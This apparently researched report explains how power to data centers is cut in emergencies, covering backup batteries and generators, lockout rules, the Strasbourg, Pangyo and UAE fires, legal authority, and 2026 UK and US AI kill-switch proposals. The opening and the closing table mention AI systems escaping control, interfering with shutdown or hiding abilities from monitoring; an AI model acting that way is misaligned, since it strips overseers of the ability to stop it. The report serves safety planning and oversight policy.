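# Cutting the power to a data center by physical intervention

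## The power sources of a data center and what shutting it off means

A data center is a building full of computers, together with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Operators often put several such buildings on one site, called a campus. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that a 300-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 200,000 American homes. Nearly all large data centers also have their own batteries and generators, because their customers pay for computers that do not stop. This backup makes them hard to switch off from outside, because if the utility disconnects the grid supply (the electricity it delivers, usually over two or more separate lines), the batteries take over, the generators start, and the computers keep working.

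On the morning of July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure in Northern Virginia took a 230,000-volt line out of service, and about 3,800 megawatts of data centers dropped off the grid without warning, according to PJM, which runs the grid in that region. The data centers had switched themselves to backup power in reaction to the disturbance. Shalin Savalia, who designs such systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*: a switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the batteries pick up the load, the generators receive a start signal, and the facility keeps computing. A utility that disconnected the lines on purpose should expect much the same response.

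Fire is the usual reason to shut off a data center. Live equipment limits where firefighters can go and how much water they can use, as it did when a data center burned in Strasbourg in 2021. An attack could also leave damaged equipment live. More recently, some researchers and lawmakers have proposed cutting the power as a last resort against AI systems that escape their developers' control.

### From the substation to the server

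The power lines to a data center start at an upstream substation owned by the utility. Smaller data centers receive power at medium voltage, roughly 1,000 to 35,000 volts. Large ones receive it at more than 100,000 volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and cable losses rise with the square of the current.

On a large campus, these lines end at a customer substation, which is on the site and usually belongs to the data center operator. Transformers there lower the electricity to medium voltage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a campus that needs 150 megawatts. Two transformers of 80 megavolt-amperes each (nearly the same as megawatts here) would be enough, but an operator who wants a spare installs three and runs them all at part load, so that two can supply the campus if the third fails.

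Power goes from the customer substation to medium-voltage switchgear, which consists of metal enclosures full of circuit breakers and switches that connect, protect and isolate circuits. The switchgear distributes power around the site, typically so that each data hall (a room full of servers) can draw on two separate feeds. Close to the hall, another transformer lowers the voltage to about 400 volts. One branch then runs to the cooling equipment, and the other runs through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which feeds the servers from batteries until the generators take over. From the UPS, power passes through distribution units to the server racks, where small converters supply the chips at around one volt.

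Operators repeat the last part of this chain many times. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun, 2026) describes a hyperscale design in which each block of servers, or pod, has its own transformer, diesel generator and two UPS systems. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, working partly from satellite images, estimate that one type of Microsoft building has a capacity of 48 megawatts in five halls of four pods each. That makes 20 transformers, 20 generators and probably 40 UPS systems per building.

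This duplication is meant to keep the servers running through any single failure or maintenance job. A responder who opens one breaker has the same electrical effect as a single failure, so the servers should stay on.

### Where the batteries and generators join

When the grid fails, the batteries act first. The most common arrangement, the double-conversion UPS, converts all grid power from alternating current to direct current and back again before it reaches the servers. The battery is connected between the two conversions, so the servers' power is not interrupted. Some operators save energy by letting grid power bypass the conversions. In that mode, the UPS takes over within a few milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

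Some data centers keep their backup batteries in the server racks instead of a battery room. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, distinguishes central UPS systems of 2 to 5 megawatts from rack-mounted ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts. The type affects how many units someone would have to switch off. A 9.6-megawatt hall, the size in the Microsoft example, would need at least 2,400 of the small units at full load. NERC also describes a rotary type with no battery, in which a flywheel carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

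The generators start next, but sources disagree about how quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say they take about 60 seconds to start and reach full output, while *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) says several minutes. According to a technical paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the American standard for emergency power, NFPA 110, sorts automatic systems by how long the load may go without power, and its slowest automatic category allows 120 seconds. When planning a shutdown, it is prudent to assume that the generators will be running about a minute after someone disconnects the grid supply. The batteries normally last longer than that, so the servers don't lose power in between.

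Data centers also differ in where their generators connect. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a layout with a generator beside each low-voltage transformer and an automatic transfer switch that selects one or the other. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Google design in which the generators feed the medium-voltage network instead. In that design, the generators can keep the switchgear that normally receives grid power live after the utility has disconnected its lines.

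Stopping a single generator may also achieve nothing. Neal, Gregg and Collins, firefighters in Loudoun County, Virginia, warn in *Response Considerations for Data Centers* that a site with eight generators may need only two or three of them at once. If one stops, the batteries and the remaining generators may make up the lost power. Their article dates from the era of lead-acid battery rooms, but its point about spare generators still applies.

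A site also may not return to the grid when the grid recovers. In July 2024 a similar fault sent about 1,500 megawatts of data centers to backup power, and NERC found that some of them had controls that count voltage dips. After a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, these controls move the site to backup and keep it there until a person reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. A responder can therefore learn little from the state of the lines outside, because the site may be running on diesel even when the grid supply is healthy.

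Newer sites differ more from the standard design. Meier and colleagues note that a data center used only for training AI models may need no UPS, because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save. Other sites are adding power sources. Since December 2025, the Irish grid operator has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes or more to provide generation on site or nearby, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the AI company xAI building its own gigawatt-scale power plant in Mississippi. Where a campus has its own plant, the grid may be the smaller source. *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (Ross and Follum, 2026) shows six different power layouts and identifies five places where a data center may store energy. A person arriving at a site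 cannot know which of these it has without a drawing of that site.

### Four end states

"Off" can mean several things here, and people who use the word loosely can get hurt.

| End state | What it means | What may still be live |
|---|---|---|
| Grid disconnected | No electricity reaches the site from the utility | Potentially everything, on batteries and generators |
| Servers off | No server has power, so computation has stopped | Switchgear, cooling, UPS and batteries, perhaps the grid supply too |
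| Site de-energized | The site is disconnected from every source of electricity and holds no dangerous charge | Nothing at that moment, but a person or an automatic control could reconnect it |
| Site electrically safe | The site is de-energized, locked against reconnection, tested for absence of voltage, and grounded where required | Nothing |

An emergency power off (EPO) control, usually a covered button near the door, cuts all power to a computer room at once, but not necessarily to the rest of the building.

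Suppose a small data center has one grid line, one generator, one UPS and one server room. The utility opens the line, which disconnects the grid, and a minute later the generator is running the whole building. An engineer presses the EPO button and the servers go off, but the generator keeps running, and the switchgear, cooling plant and battery stay live. The building is de-energized once the engineer stops the generator, isolates the UPS and has its battery safely discharged. But the generator's controls may still be set to start it whenever grid voltage is missing, and the utility could close the line again. The building is electrically safe only after the crew has locked out both sources and tested the conductors.

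A site can skip the first step in the table. If the engineer had pressed the button before anyone called the utility, the servers would have been off while the grid was still connected.

To stop computation, it is enough to have the servers off and somebody preventing the power from coming back. Firefighters working close to the equipment, and electricians who have to touch it, need the site, or at least their part of it, to be electrically safe. According to the *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the report on the Strasbourg fire by the French industrial accident bureau BEA-RI, this requires stopping the main supply, neutralizing the generators and discharging the backup batteries. The batteries are harder to make safe because opening a breaker disconnects them without emptying them.

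Under the US federal workplace safety rule 29 CFR 1910.333, workers must treat a de-energized conductor as live until someone has locked or tagged it out. The crew must disconnect the circuit from all its sources, release any stored energy that could endanger people, and, with narrow exceptions, put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting device. A qualified person then checks that the equipment cannot restart and tests the conductors for voltage, including voltage fed back from an unexpected source. Above 600 volts, that person must also check that the tester works immediately before and after using it.

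The same rule forbids relying only on push buttons, selector switches or interlocks to de-energize a circuit. Pressing an EPO button may well stop the servers, but it is not enough to allow anyone to open a cabinet and reach inside.

Parts below 50 volts are exempt, as long as leaving them live adds no danger of burns or electrical explosion. Many existing server racks distribute power at 48 volts, just under that limit. Song and colleagues describe a shift toward 800 volts of direct current in the racks of AI data centers. At that voltage, the hazard extends from the electrical rooms into the server hall.

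The rule applies to each circuit separately, so a crew can make one room safe while the next stays live. This is sensible for most repairs and many small fires. To make a whole site safe, the crew has to repeat the procedure at every source, and the building in the Microsoft example has 20 generators.

### The people involved

The operator's engineers matter most because they know which breaker feeds what, have authority over the equipment on the site, and would normally stop the generators and open the switchgear. Neal and colleagues write that alarm systems often notify the engineers before the fire department, and that the engineers may have investigated by the time the first engine arrives. They can also often move computing work to other server rooms before a room loses power. At night a site may have only a technician or two on duty, with the electrical specialists on call at home.

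Guards control the gates and doors, and may be the first to see smoke and call for help. They can let responders in and tell them who is still inside. Their job does not usually include switching electrical equipment.

The fire service takes charge of the emergency under an incident commander, who directs all responders at the scene. The commander can ask the operator and the utility to cut the power and can keep crews back until they have done so. Firefighters can press an EPO button, but Neal and colleagues advise considering it only when there is an immediate threat to life. One building manager warned them that pressing it could cost millions of dollars. Firefighters ordinarily leave medium-voltage switchgear to people with the right electrical training.

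A utility crew can disconnect the lines at the upstream substation, sometimes remotely. Its authority normally ends where the customer's equipment begins. BEA-RI reports that at Strasbourg the local utility declined to work on the secondary substation feeding the burning building because the customer owned it.

Police can close roads, hold a perimeter, protect the crews and deal with anyone who obstructs them. They have no special electrical expertise, so they need the engineers or the utility to do the switching.

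## How long power cuts took at burning data centers

The most detailed public record of an emergency power cut at a data center comes from the fire that destroyed one of the French cloud company OVH's buildings in Strasbourg on March 10, 2021. Investigators from BEA-RI visited the site the next day, questioned the operator, the fire service and the utility, and established when most of the steps happened, to the minute. Two later fires, in South Korea in 2022 and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, also ended in a complete shutdown, but the published accounts don't include the time the power went off.

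### Strasbourg, minute by minute

The Strasbourg site had five buildings, SBG1 to SBG5, and all but SBG5 were in use. Two 20,000-volt lines supplied grid power, and diesel generators and rooms of lead batteries provided backup. One guard and two technicians were on duty that night.

A fire alarm went off in the guard post at 00:35. Two minutes later the guard reached a power room on the ground floor of SBG2 and found thick black smoke. The staff were out of the building by 00:39, and the guard called the fire service at 00:42. The fire service alerted the local electricity utility at 00:52, while its engines were still on their way.

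BEA-RI puts the order to cut the power at 00:58. The first firefighters arrived a minute later and saw electric arcs in the power room, so they laid out a hose and waited for somebody to turn the electricity off.

OVH's staff cut the backup power first, to SBG2 at 01:13 and to the other three buildings at 01:28. They did this while the grid supply was still on so that the generators would not start when the utility disconnected the lines.

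The utility's on-call crew arrived at 01:27. The fire was already too large for anyone to work at the substation beside SBG2, and the crew did not get permission to cut the supply at the customer substation either, because of the danger from the fire. The utility therefore disconnected the site by remote control at the upstream substation, and the cut took effect at 01:50.

That should have left only the batteries. At 02:14, 24 minutes later, the fire service recorded that there was still current in SBG2.

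The fire spread in the meantime. Smoke reached detectors on every floor of SBG2 within 15 minutes of the first alarm. At 01:28 firefighters began spraying water on the front of the building, although the site still had power. By 01:42 the whole first floor was burning and they could no longer stop the fire from spreading upward. By 02:00 all of SBG2 was alight. A fireboat requested at 01:49 arrived at 02:57 and helped protect the neighboring buildings. Firefighters had the fire under control at 06:45 and put it out at 10:02.

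### When was the power off?

BEA-RI's report contains two answers. Its own estimate is that the site was electrically secure from about 02:30. Its account of the fire service's work says that there was no more current on the site from 03:28. Counting from the order at 00:58, the times are:

- 52 minutes until the utility disconnected the grid supply;
- 92 minutes until the site was secure, by the investigators' estimate;
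- 150 minutes until the fire service recorded no current.

The fire service also published a report of its own, which disagrees with BEA-RI on some of this. According to a summary by Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, it has the utility arriving at 01:20, running into difficulties, and effectively disconnecting the supply only at 03:28. It adds that current was still present in the inverters at that time. (Inverters are the part of a UPS that turns battery power into alternating current for the servers.)

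TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* says that the utility's technicians took two hours to cut the power. That figure probably covers the 128 minutes from the crew's arrival at 01:20 to the fire service's end time of 03:28. By BEA-RI's times, the same job took 23 minutes, from 01:27 to 01:50.

The two official reports contradict each other on when the grid supply went off. The earlier time is more convincing because BEA-RI also questioned the utility, which did the switching and should know when its breakers opened. The fire service was better placed to notice that something on the site was still live, whatever its power source.

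The 02:30 estimate is uncertain because it depends partly on the utility's judgment that the batteries would last about 20 minutes after the grid and the generators had gone. BEA-RI says the 02:14 entry in the fire service's log supports this figure, but that entry shows current after 24 minutes, so 20 was too short. Batteries also run down only while they are powering something, so if the fire had destroyed the servers or the cables leading to them, some batteries could have kept their charge for much longer. For planning a similar operation, 92 minutes is therefore an optimistic figure.

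Even the longest of the three intervals doesn't show when the site became electrically safe, because BEA-RI's timeline has no entry for locking out or testing the equipment. It also doesn't record when the servers stopped, the time that would matter most to someone trying to halt the computing rather than fight a fire.

### What caused the delay

The fire service called the utility early, and the order to cut the power came within 23 minutes of the first alarm. Most of the delay came after the order, and BEA-RI attributes it to how the site was built and the lack of a plan.

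The site had no main cutoff that people could easily reach during a fire, so OVH's staff could disable their own generators but had to rely on the utility to disconnect the site from the grid. The utility's crew arrived 35 minutes after the alert and took another 23 minutes to cut the supply. BEA-RI notes that cutting two lines at the upstream substation takes longer than using a switch on the site, because somebody needs extra time to assess the situation and act.

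The utility made the final cut remotely, so in principle it did not need to send anyone to the site. A plan agreed in advance might have saved much of the hour between the alert and the cut. But if the utility had opened the lines at 00:58, the generators would presumably have started, because OVH had not yet disabled them. The two organizations needed to coordinate and had no written procedure for it.

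Before the crew arrived, the utility had refused to operate the substation that fed SBG2 because the customer owned it. By the time the crew arrived, the fire was too close to the substation for anyone to work there. A legal right to operate the equipment would have helped only if someone had used it in the first few minutes.

OVH also had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started automatically despite the fire. It had disabled those at SBG2 15 minutes after the order and those at the rest of the site after 30 minutes. This probably did not lengthen the operation, because OVH finished 22 minutes before the utility disconnected the grid. At a site where the utility could disconnect the grid immediately, disabling the generators might well be the slowest step.

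SBG2 alone held 800 batteries, each weighing 30 kilograms, and no one knew precisely how long they would last. Firefighters therefore couldn't tell when it would be safe to use large amounts of water, even after the other power sources were gone.

The fire service had no prepared drawing of the site's access, hazards and shutoffs (a pre-incident plan). OVH's on-call staff partly made up for this by finding people with electrical expertise during the night. BEA-RI lists their help among the factors that limited the damage.

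SBG2 might have burned down even if its power had been cut faster. If OVH had been able to disconnect the building from the grid at 01:13, when it finished with the building's backup power, the batteries would have lasted 20 minutes and the building would have lost power at 01:33 instead of some time after 02:14. But BEA-RI says in one place that the whole first floor was already burning at 01:28, and in another that this had happened by 01:42.

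SBG2's wooden floors, openings that let outside air cool the servers, and lack of an automatic extinguishing system also contributed, as did a weak public water main. BEA-RI says that firefighters had a single hydrant delivering less than 60 cubic meters an hour, while OVH (2022) replied that there were two hydrants and that it did not know whether the fire service had used the second. BEA-RI concludes that even adequate water would probably not have saved SBG2, because firefighters could not have applied it soon enough. But an earlier power cut would have given them more time to protect the neighboring buildings. Fire destroyed four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, where detectors did not respond in large numbers until about 50 minutes after the first alarm.

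In its July 2022 reply, OVH said it had introduced emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and rewritten the electrical documentation at its sites so that firefighters could understand it. Every OVH site was inspected within four months of the fire. The company was also installing remote controls that cut power zone by zone, so that an emergency in one area would not interrupt service to customers elsewhere. These measures address most of BEA-RI's criticisms, but OVH doesn't say in the letter how quickly the power to a building should now be cut, or whether anyone has timed it.

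The Strasbourg site had a second emergency the following week, when staff found smoke in a room of unconnected batteries at 6:50 p.m. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reports that firefighters contained it and that the power to the remaining data centers went off, but it doesn't say how long the cut took. A second measurement would have shown how much recent experience helps, because the people involved had just been through the same thing.

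### Pangyo: the clock started late

On October 15, 2022, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in the third basement of a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul. SK C&C ran the building, and its tenants included Kakao, whose messaging app most South Koreans use, and Naver, the country's other leading internet company. Unlike OVH, SK C&C had to turn off computers that belonged to other large companies.

Press reports disagree about when the fire began and when the power went off. Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident"* reports that the South Korean ministry said on the first day that the fire started at about 3:19 p.m. and "service power" went off at about 3:22. DatacenterDynamics reports that the fire started at 3:30 and the power went off immediately. Asia Economy's *Police Complete Second Investigation of SK C&C Pangyo Campus Fire* gives 3:33 as the start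 of the fire. But Baek's *Kakao, SK C&C expected to clash over compensation for messenger service outage* (2022) cites the fire authority's account that firefighters asked SK C&C to cut the power at 4:52, an hour and a half after the ministry said it had gone off.

The most likely explanation is that the building lost power twice. The first loss was partial and unintentional. When the ministry presented its findings in December, Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT* that heat from the fire had apparently damaged and stopped some of the UPS units above the battery room. Reporting on a ministry meeting at the site the day after the fire, Oh also wrote that the fire had cut power to the area containing Kakao's equipment. Park (2022), in *Kakao, SK in blame game over fire at data center*, reported that Kakao's chief executive said the battery fire had taken down thousands of the company's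 servers.

The second power loss was deliberate and covered the whole data center. Gas extinguishers had failed to stop the battery fire, and firefighters then wanted to use water. They asked for the power to be cut first, and SK C&C agreed. In Cha's transcript of the ministry's briefing, heat also stopped some of the UPS units before the decision to cut the power, which was made to prevent electrical leakage when firefighters sprayed water.

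On this reading, 3:22 is the official time of the partial failure, and the total cut came some time after 4:52. Cha's report of the December findings says when firefighters put the fire out (11:45 p.m.) and when power returned (about 5 a.m. on October 19), but not when the total cut happened. Shin (2022), in *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*, says the findings confirmed the timeline already reported, which doesn't supply the missing time. The later start times for the fire are less plausible, since SK C&C says it was already evacuating its tenants' employees at 3:23. They may reflect when users began to notice trouble, as Kakao's services started failing at about 3:30.

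Nobody outside the investigation can say how long SK C&C took to turn the building off. It may have been quick, since the operator did the switching itself and the reports mention no wait for a utility crew. Reaching the decision to cut the power is what took time at Pangyo, as 93 minutes passed between the start of the fire and the fire authority's request. In Strasbourg, that stage took 23 minutes from the alarm, and the electrical work took most of the next few hours.

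The tenants' part in that decision is disputed. According to Lee, in *SK C&C "Reported Fire to Kakao Within 4 Minutes"...Tense Standoff*, SK C&C says firefighters had told it that water was unavoidable, and that it then informed and consulted Kakao about the power cut at 4:40. It says it spoke to two Kakao affiliates at 4:42 and 4:43, and it released phone records to support its account. Kakao says it was notified at 4:53 and began redirecting traffic to another data center at 5:02.

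Kakao denies that there was any consultation, and there was hardly time for one if the fire authority made its request at 4:52 and Kakao heard about it at 4:53. If SK C&C's records are right, Kakao knew at least 12 minutes before the request, which would mean that firefighters had first raised the subject informally. Both accounts could be partly true, with a warning at 4:40 and a final notice at 4:53. Neither company has claimed that Kakao could have refused.

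Kakao's statements about the effect of the cut are hard to reconcile. One official told The Korea Times, according to DatacenterDynamics, that the company had begun copying its data after the fire broke out and that the unexpected shutdown stopped it. Later, in Kang's *"Announced First" VS "Found Out by Phone Call"*, a Kakao official said that "most servers" had been unusable since immediately after the fire started, and that the argument over notification therefore no longer mattered much. Some servers were probably still running until the second cut, and those are the ones it would have affected.

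Afterwards, the ministry asked SK C&C for changes similar to those at OVH. It wanted the company to be able to cut power to the affected area alone, without entering that area. SK C&C had a fire manual but had never rehearsed for a fire on this scale. An official of the National Fire Agency said at the December briefing that the agency had only just drafted a procedure for data centers and hoped to finish it by January 2023.

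Restoring power to the building took about three and a half days, and Kakao needed more than five days to restore its services completely. After a fire at a government data center in Daejeon in September 2025, South Korea needed 95 days to restore all the affected services, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

### The United Arab Emirates: supply and generators off, time unknown

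The most recent case happened during a war. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. AWS later confirmed the objects were drones. Fortune (2026) reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three AWS facilities in the region, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain.

Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) reproduces the timed updates that AWS posted on its public status page. In the first, at 5:19 p.m., AWS mentioned only a "localized power issue". At 9:41 p.m., AWS wrote that the fire department had "shut off power to the facility and generators" while fighting the fire.

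This is the only one of the three cases in which the operator, AWS, says outright that the fire department turned off both the grid supply and the generators. AWS does not say whether firefighters operated the controls themselves or told its engineers and the utility what to turn off, and it does not mention the batteries.

AWS published no time for the shutoff, and its updates establish only that it happened within 5 hours and 11 minutes of the strike. The notice at 5:19 doesn't narrow this down, because the power problem it describes could equally have come from the explosion. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes a later statement in which AWS said that the strikes had disrupted power delivery to its equipment, so some of the electricity may have been off before the fire department did anything.

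The updates show that the authorities in the Emirates were able to keep a large company's data center off for many hours, although damage to the building meant that AWS could not have restarted everything at once anyway. At 9:41 p.m. AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. At 6:01 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the strike, it had no estimate of when power would return. Later that day it expected recovery to take at least another day, partly because it had to repair the building and coordinate with the local authorities.

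### The measured times

The table lists the end points separately because using a single figure for each fire would mean comparing different things. Only the Strasbourg rows give the time from an order to the completed action.

| Case | Start | End | Time | What was off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, SBG2 only | Order to cut, 00:58 | Staff cut backup power to SBG2, 01:13 | 15 min | Generator backup for one building; grid supply still on |
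| Strasbourg, four buildings | Order to cut, 00:58 | Staff cut the remaining backup power, 01:28 | 30 min | Generator backup for the whole site; grid supply still on |
| Strasbourg, whole site | Order to cut, 00:58 | Utility opened the upstream supply, 01:50 | 52 min | Grid supply and generators; current still present in SBG2 at 02:14 |
| Strasbourg, whole site | Order to cut, 00:58 | Investigators' estimate, about 02:30 | 92 min | All sources, if the batteries had run down as expected |
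| Strasbourg, whole site | Order to cut, 00:58 | Fire service's record, 03:28 | 150 min | All current on the site by one account; inverters still live by another |
| Pangyo, first loss | Fire started, about 3:19 p.m. | Heat stopped some UPS units, about 3:22 p.m. | About 3 min | Some of the servers, by accident |
| Pangyo, total cut | Request to cut, 4:52 p.m. | Not published | Unknown | Power to the whole data center |
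| AWS, United Arab Emirates | Drone strike, about 4:30 p.m. | Some time before the 9:41 p.m. update | Less than 5 h 11 min | Grid supply and generators; AWS does not mention batteries |

Only one shutdown has a reliable timeline, and it may not be typical. The Strasbourg fire was officially investigated because it was a disaster. A battery-room fire where the operator cuts the power in ten minutes is unlikely to get a detailed report, so the public record probably leans towards slow shutdowns.

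Strasbourg was also an easy case because it was small. In 2016 OVH registered 12.5 megawatts of generators there, measured by the fuel they burn, which would yield perhaps 5 megawatts of electricity. The site had grown since then, but the Microsoft example has an estimated 48 megawatts in a single building. Pangyo was larger, with two buildings and, by Kakao's count, 32,000 Kakao servers, but it was still far smaller than the largest AI campuses, so none of these power-cut times applies directly to them.

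The fires also sped up the power cuts in some ways and slowed them in others. They gave everyone a reason to hurry, and in Strasbourg the operator, the utility and the fire service all wanted the power off within half an hour of the alarm. But heat and smoke kept people away from the switches they would normally have used. Without a fire, OVH's staff or contractors could probably have opened the customer substation and avoided most of the wait for the utility, though they would have had much less reason to do so at one in the morning.

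## Who may order the power cut

Cutting the power to a data center requires the authority to order the cut, permission to enter the site, and permission to operate the equipment. When the operator agrees, its own engineers can enter and operate the equipment. When it refuses, wants to wait or can't be reached, responders usually find that the law divides these powers among different people. At Strasbourg the fire service could enter the site and demand the cut, but it relied on OVH to disable the generators and on the utility to disconnect the grid supply.

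### What a fire officer can order

Most US states base their fire law on the International Fire Code, a model text from the International Code Council that states and cities adopt with their own changes. The officer in charge at a fire or other emergency "involving the protection of life or property" may direct any operation needed to control a fire or carry out a rescue, and may take any other action necessary in the reasonable performance of duty. The code also forbids people to obstruct the fire department or disobey its lawful commands, so a guard who refuses to open the gate during a fire breaks the law wherever this text applies.

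Under a separate provision, a fire code official may authorize disconnecting a building's utility service to make emergency operations safe or to remove an immediate hazard. The official must notify the utility and, where possible, the owner and occupant. If there is no time to tell the owner and occupant beforehand, written notice can follow. The official doesn't need their consent or a court order.

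A data center's generators and batteries are not utility service, so an officer who wants them shut off has to rely on the general emergency authority. That should be enough in a fire, since a generator feeding burning switchgear is as dangerous as the utility line. But if the officer asks only for "the utilities" to be disconnected, the generators and batteries may be left on and keep the building running.

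The US Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that firefighters don't need a warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find the cause. For a later, separate visit, they need consent, a warrant or a new emergency.

In England and Wales, section 44 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 similarly lets an authorised firefighter do anything he or she reasonably believes necessary to put out a fire or protect life and property, including entering premises by force without the owner's consent. Obstructing the firefighter without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The section doesn't specifically mention electricity, but "anything" presumably includes cutting the power.

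The two laws differ more when nothing is burning. The British Act defines an emergency as something likely to cause death, serious injury, serious illness or serious environmental harm, and firefighters may respond only as part of their service's legal functions. An AI system stealing money from banks would not qualify. The American wording is wider because it includes property, but the officer must still be doing a fire officer's job. A fire chief would have a weak legal case for closing an undamaged data center because of what its computers were calculating.

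### What a warrant adds

Police who want to enter a data center against the operator's wishes normally need a warrant. Under Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can authorize officers to search for and seize evidence of a crime, items that are illegal to possess, and property used or intended for use in a crime. The warrant must identify the place to be searched and the items to be seized. If officers announce themselves and the people inside refuse to admit them, federal law allows the officers to break in. They may bring helpers, such as an electrician, as long as an officer is present.

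A warrant allows officers to enter a data center but gives them only limited authority to cut its power. They can disconnect the servers named in the warrant, because they can't take them away otherwise. The warrant doesn't order the company to stop operating, and officers would struggle to justify blacking out a building full of other customers' computers to collect one rack. To shut down a whole campus with a warrant, prosecutors would have to persuade a judge that the entire site was evidence or an instrument of crime.

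At a small data center, a broad seizure can have nearly the same effect as a shutdown. In April 2009, FBI agents took servers from Core IP Networks, a hosting company in Dallas, during a fraud investigation. The company's chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data.

Ordinary warrants are also meant for investigations, not emergencies. Officers have up to 14 days to carry one out, and must do it between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge finds good cause for a night search. A judge can issue one by telephone, which saves time. Police can enter without a warrant if they reasonably believe that somebody inside faces serious injury or that evidence is about to be destroyed. Neither exception fits well if the data center only does the computing and the danger is somewhere else.

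A court can also make other companies help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI with surveillance equipment on its lines. A judge might similarly order a utility or a landlord to help with a warrant at a data center. The limits of this power are uncertain. Apple fought an order to help unlock an iPhone in 2016, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

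### Where the utility's authority ends

In the US National Electrical Code, the boundary between the utility and its customer is the service point, where the utility's facilities connect to the wiring of the premises. The utility can open breakers on its own side without entering the site, but it needs a valid reason under its contract or its tariff (the terms of service that a regulator approves). Tariffs commonly allow immediate disconnection in case of danger, so a request from an incident commander at a fire should be enough. A telephone call from a worried official might not be, and a utility that cuts off a large customer without good grounds could face a claim for damages.

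On a large campus, the service point may be at the high-voltage side of the customer substation, which makes the operator responsible for nearly everything inside the fence. At other sites, the utility owns the substation too. Responders can't tell who owns the substation by looking at it, so a pre-incident plan should mark the boundary and name who may operate the switches on each side.

Owning a breaker, or having the right to order it opened, doesn't qualify anyone, including a fire officer, to operate it. US workplace safety rules let only qualified persons work on or near exposed live parts, meaning people who have trained on that kind of equipment and shown that they understand its hazards. In Britain, the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require workers to have enough knowledge or experience to prevent danger, or to be properly supervised.

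The people who would carry out the order can sometimes refuse. A US regulation protects employees who refuse a task in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if they have no safer alternative and no time to call in an inspector. A commander with the authority to order a breaker opened may therefore find nobody willing to do it.

### Why people hesitate

Neal and colleagues teach fire crews to keep a data center running if they can, because an accidental shutdown could damage security and the economy nationwide. The sites in their county handled credit card transactions and a large part of the internet's traffic. They want crews to make every decision about the building's systems with its engineers, and describe a call where this worked well. An overheated fan in an air handler had filled part of a server room with smoke, but the staff had already cut the power to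 that one unit, and the servers stayed on.

Getting the engineers' agreement before cutting the power is good advice for an overheated fan, but in a battery fire it can waste time that the crew doesn't have. The engineers work for the company that will bear the losses, so a commander who waits for them to agree gives the operator a veto that the fire code does not give it.

Fear of being sued could add to the delay. The International Fire Code shields officials from personal liability for acts done in good faith and without malice. English law is less protective. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the Court of Appeal held a fire authority liable after an officer had the sprinklers turned off at a computer company's building in Basingstoke, which then burned down. English courts don't generally hold a fire service liable for fighting a fire badly, but they may if it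 carelessly makes matters worse. Cutting the power could make matters worse, for example by stopping an electric fire pump, so an officer has good reason to ask what else is on the circuit.

In its reply to the Strasbourg investigators, OVH acknowledged that cutting a data center's power directly affects thousands of its customers. It was installing zone-by-zone cutoffs, which would limit that effect. It also planned to consult fire services on the design of new buildings so that the services could approve the emergency procedures in advance.

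Zone cutoffs should make officers more willing to act, since a mistake would do less harm. But officers have to know which zone is on fire, which is hard once smoke has spread through a building, as it did at Strasbourg. BEA-RI had also recommended that OVH practice its cutoff procedures in drills. In its reply, OVH mentioned a debriefing with the local fire service and a new department for industrial risks, but no drills. Zone cutoffs are also little help for stopping a computation that runs across the whole site.

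### Two proposals for AI emergencies

In 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed powers for a case that fire law doesn't cover, in which the software running in a building is dangerous but nothing is wrong with the building itself.

The British text, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with the support of 11 others, including two Conservatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American text, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

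| | UK amendment | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of State | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this poses a catastrophic risk | A finding that one of four things has happened: interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown controls; or loss of control |
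| Who must prepare | Operators of data centers used to train or run AI | Companies that sell access to models developed with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from them |
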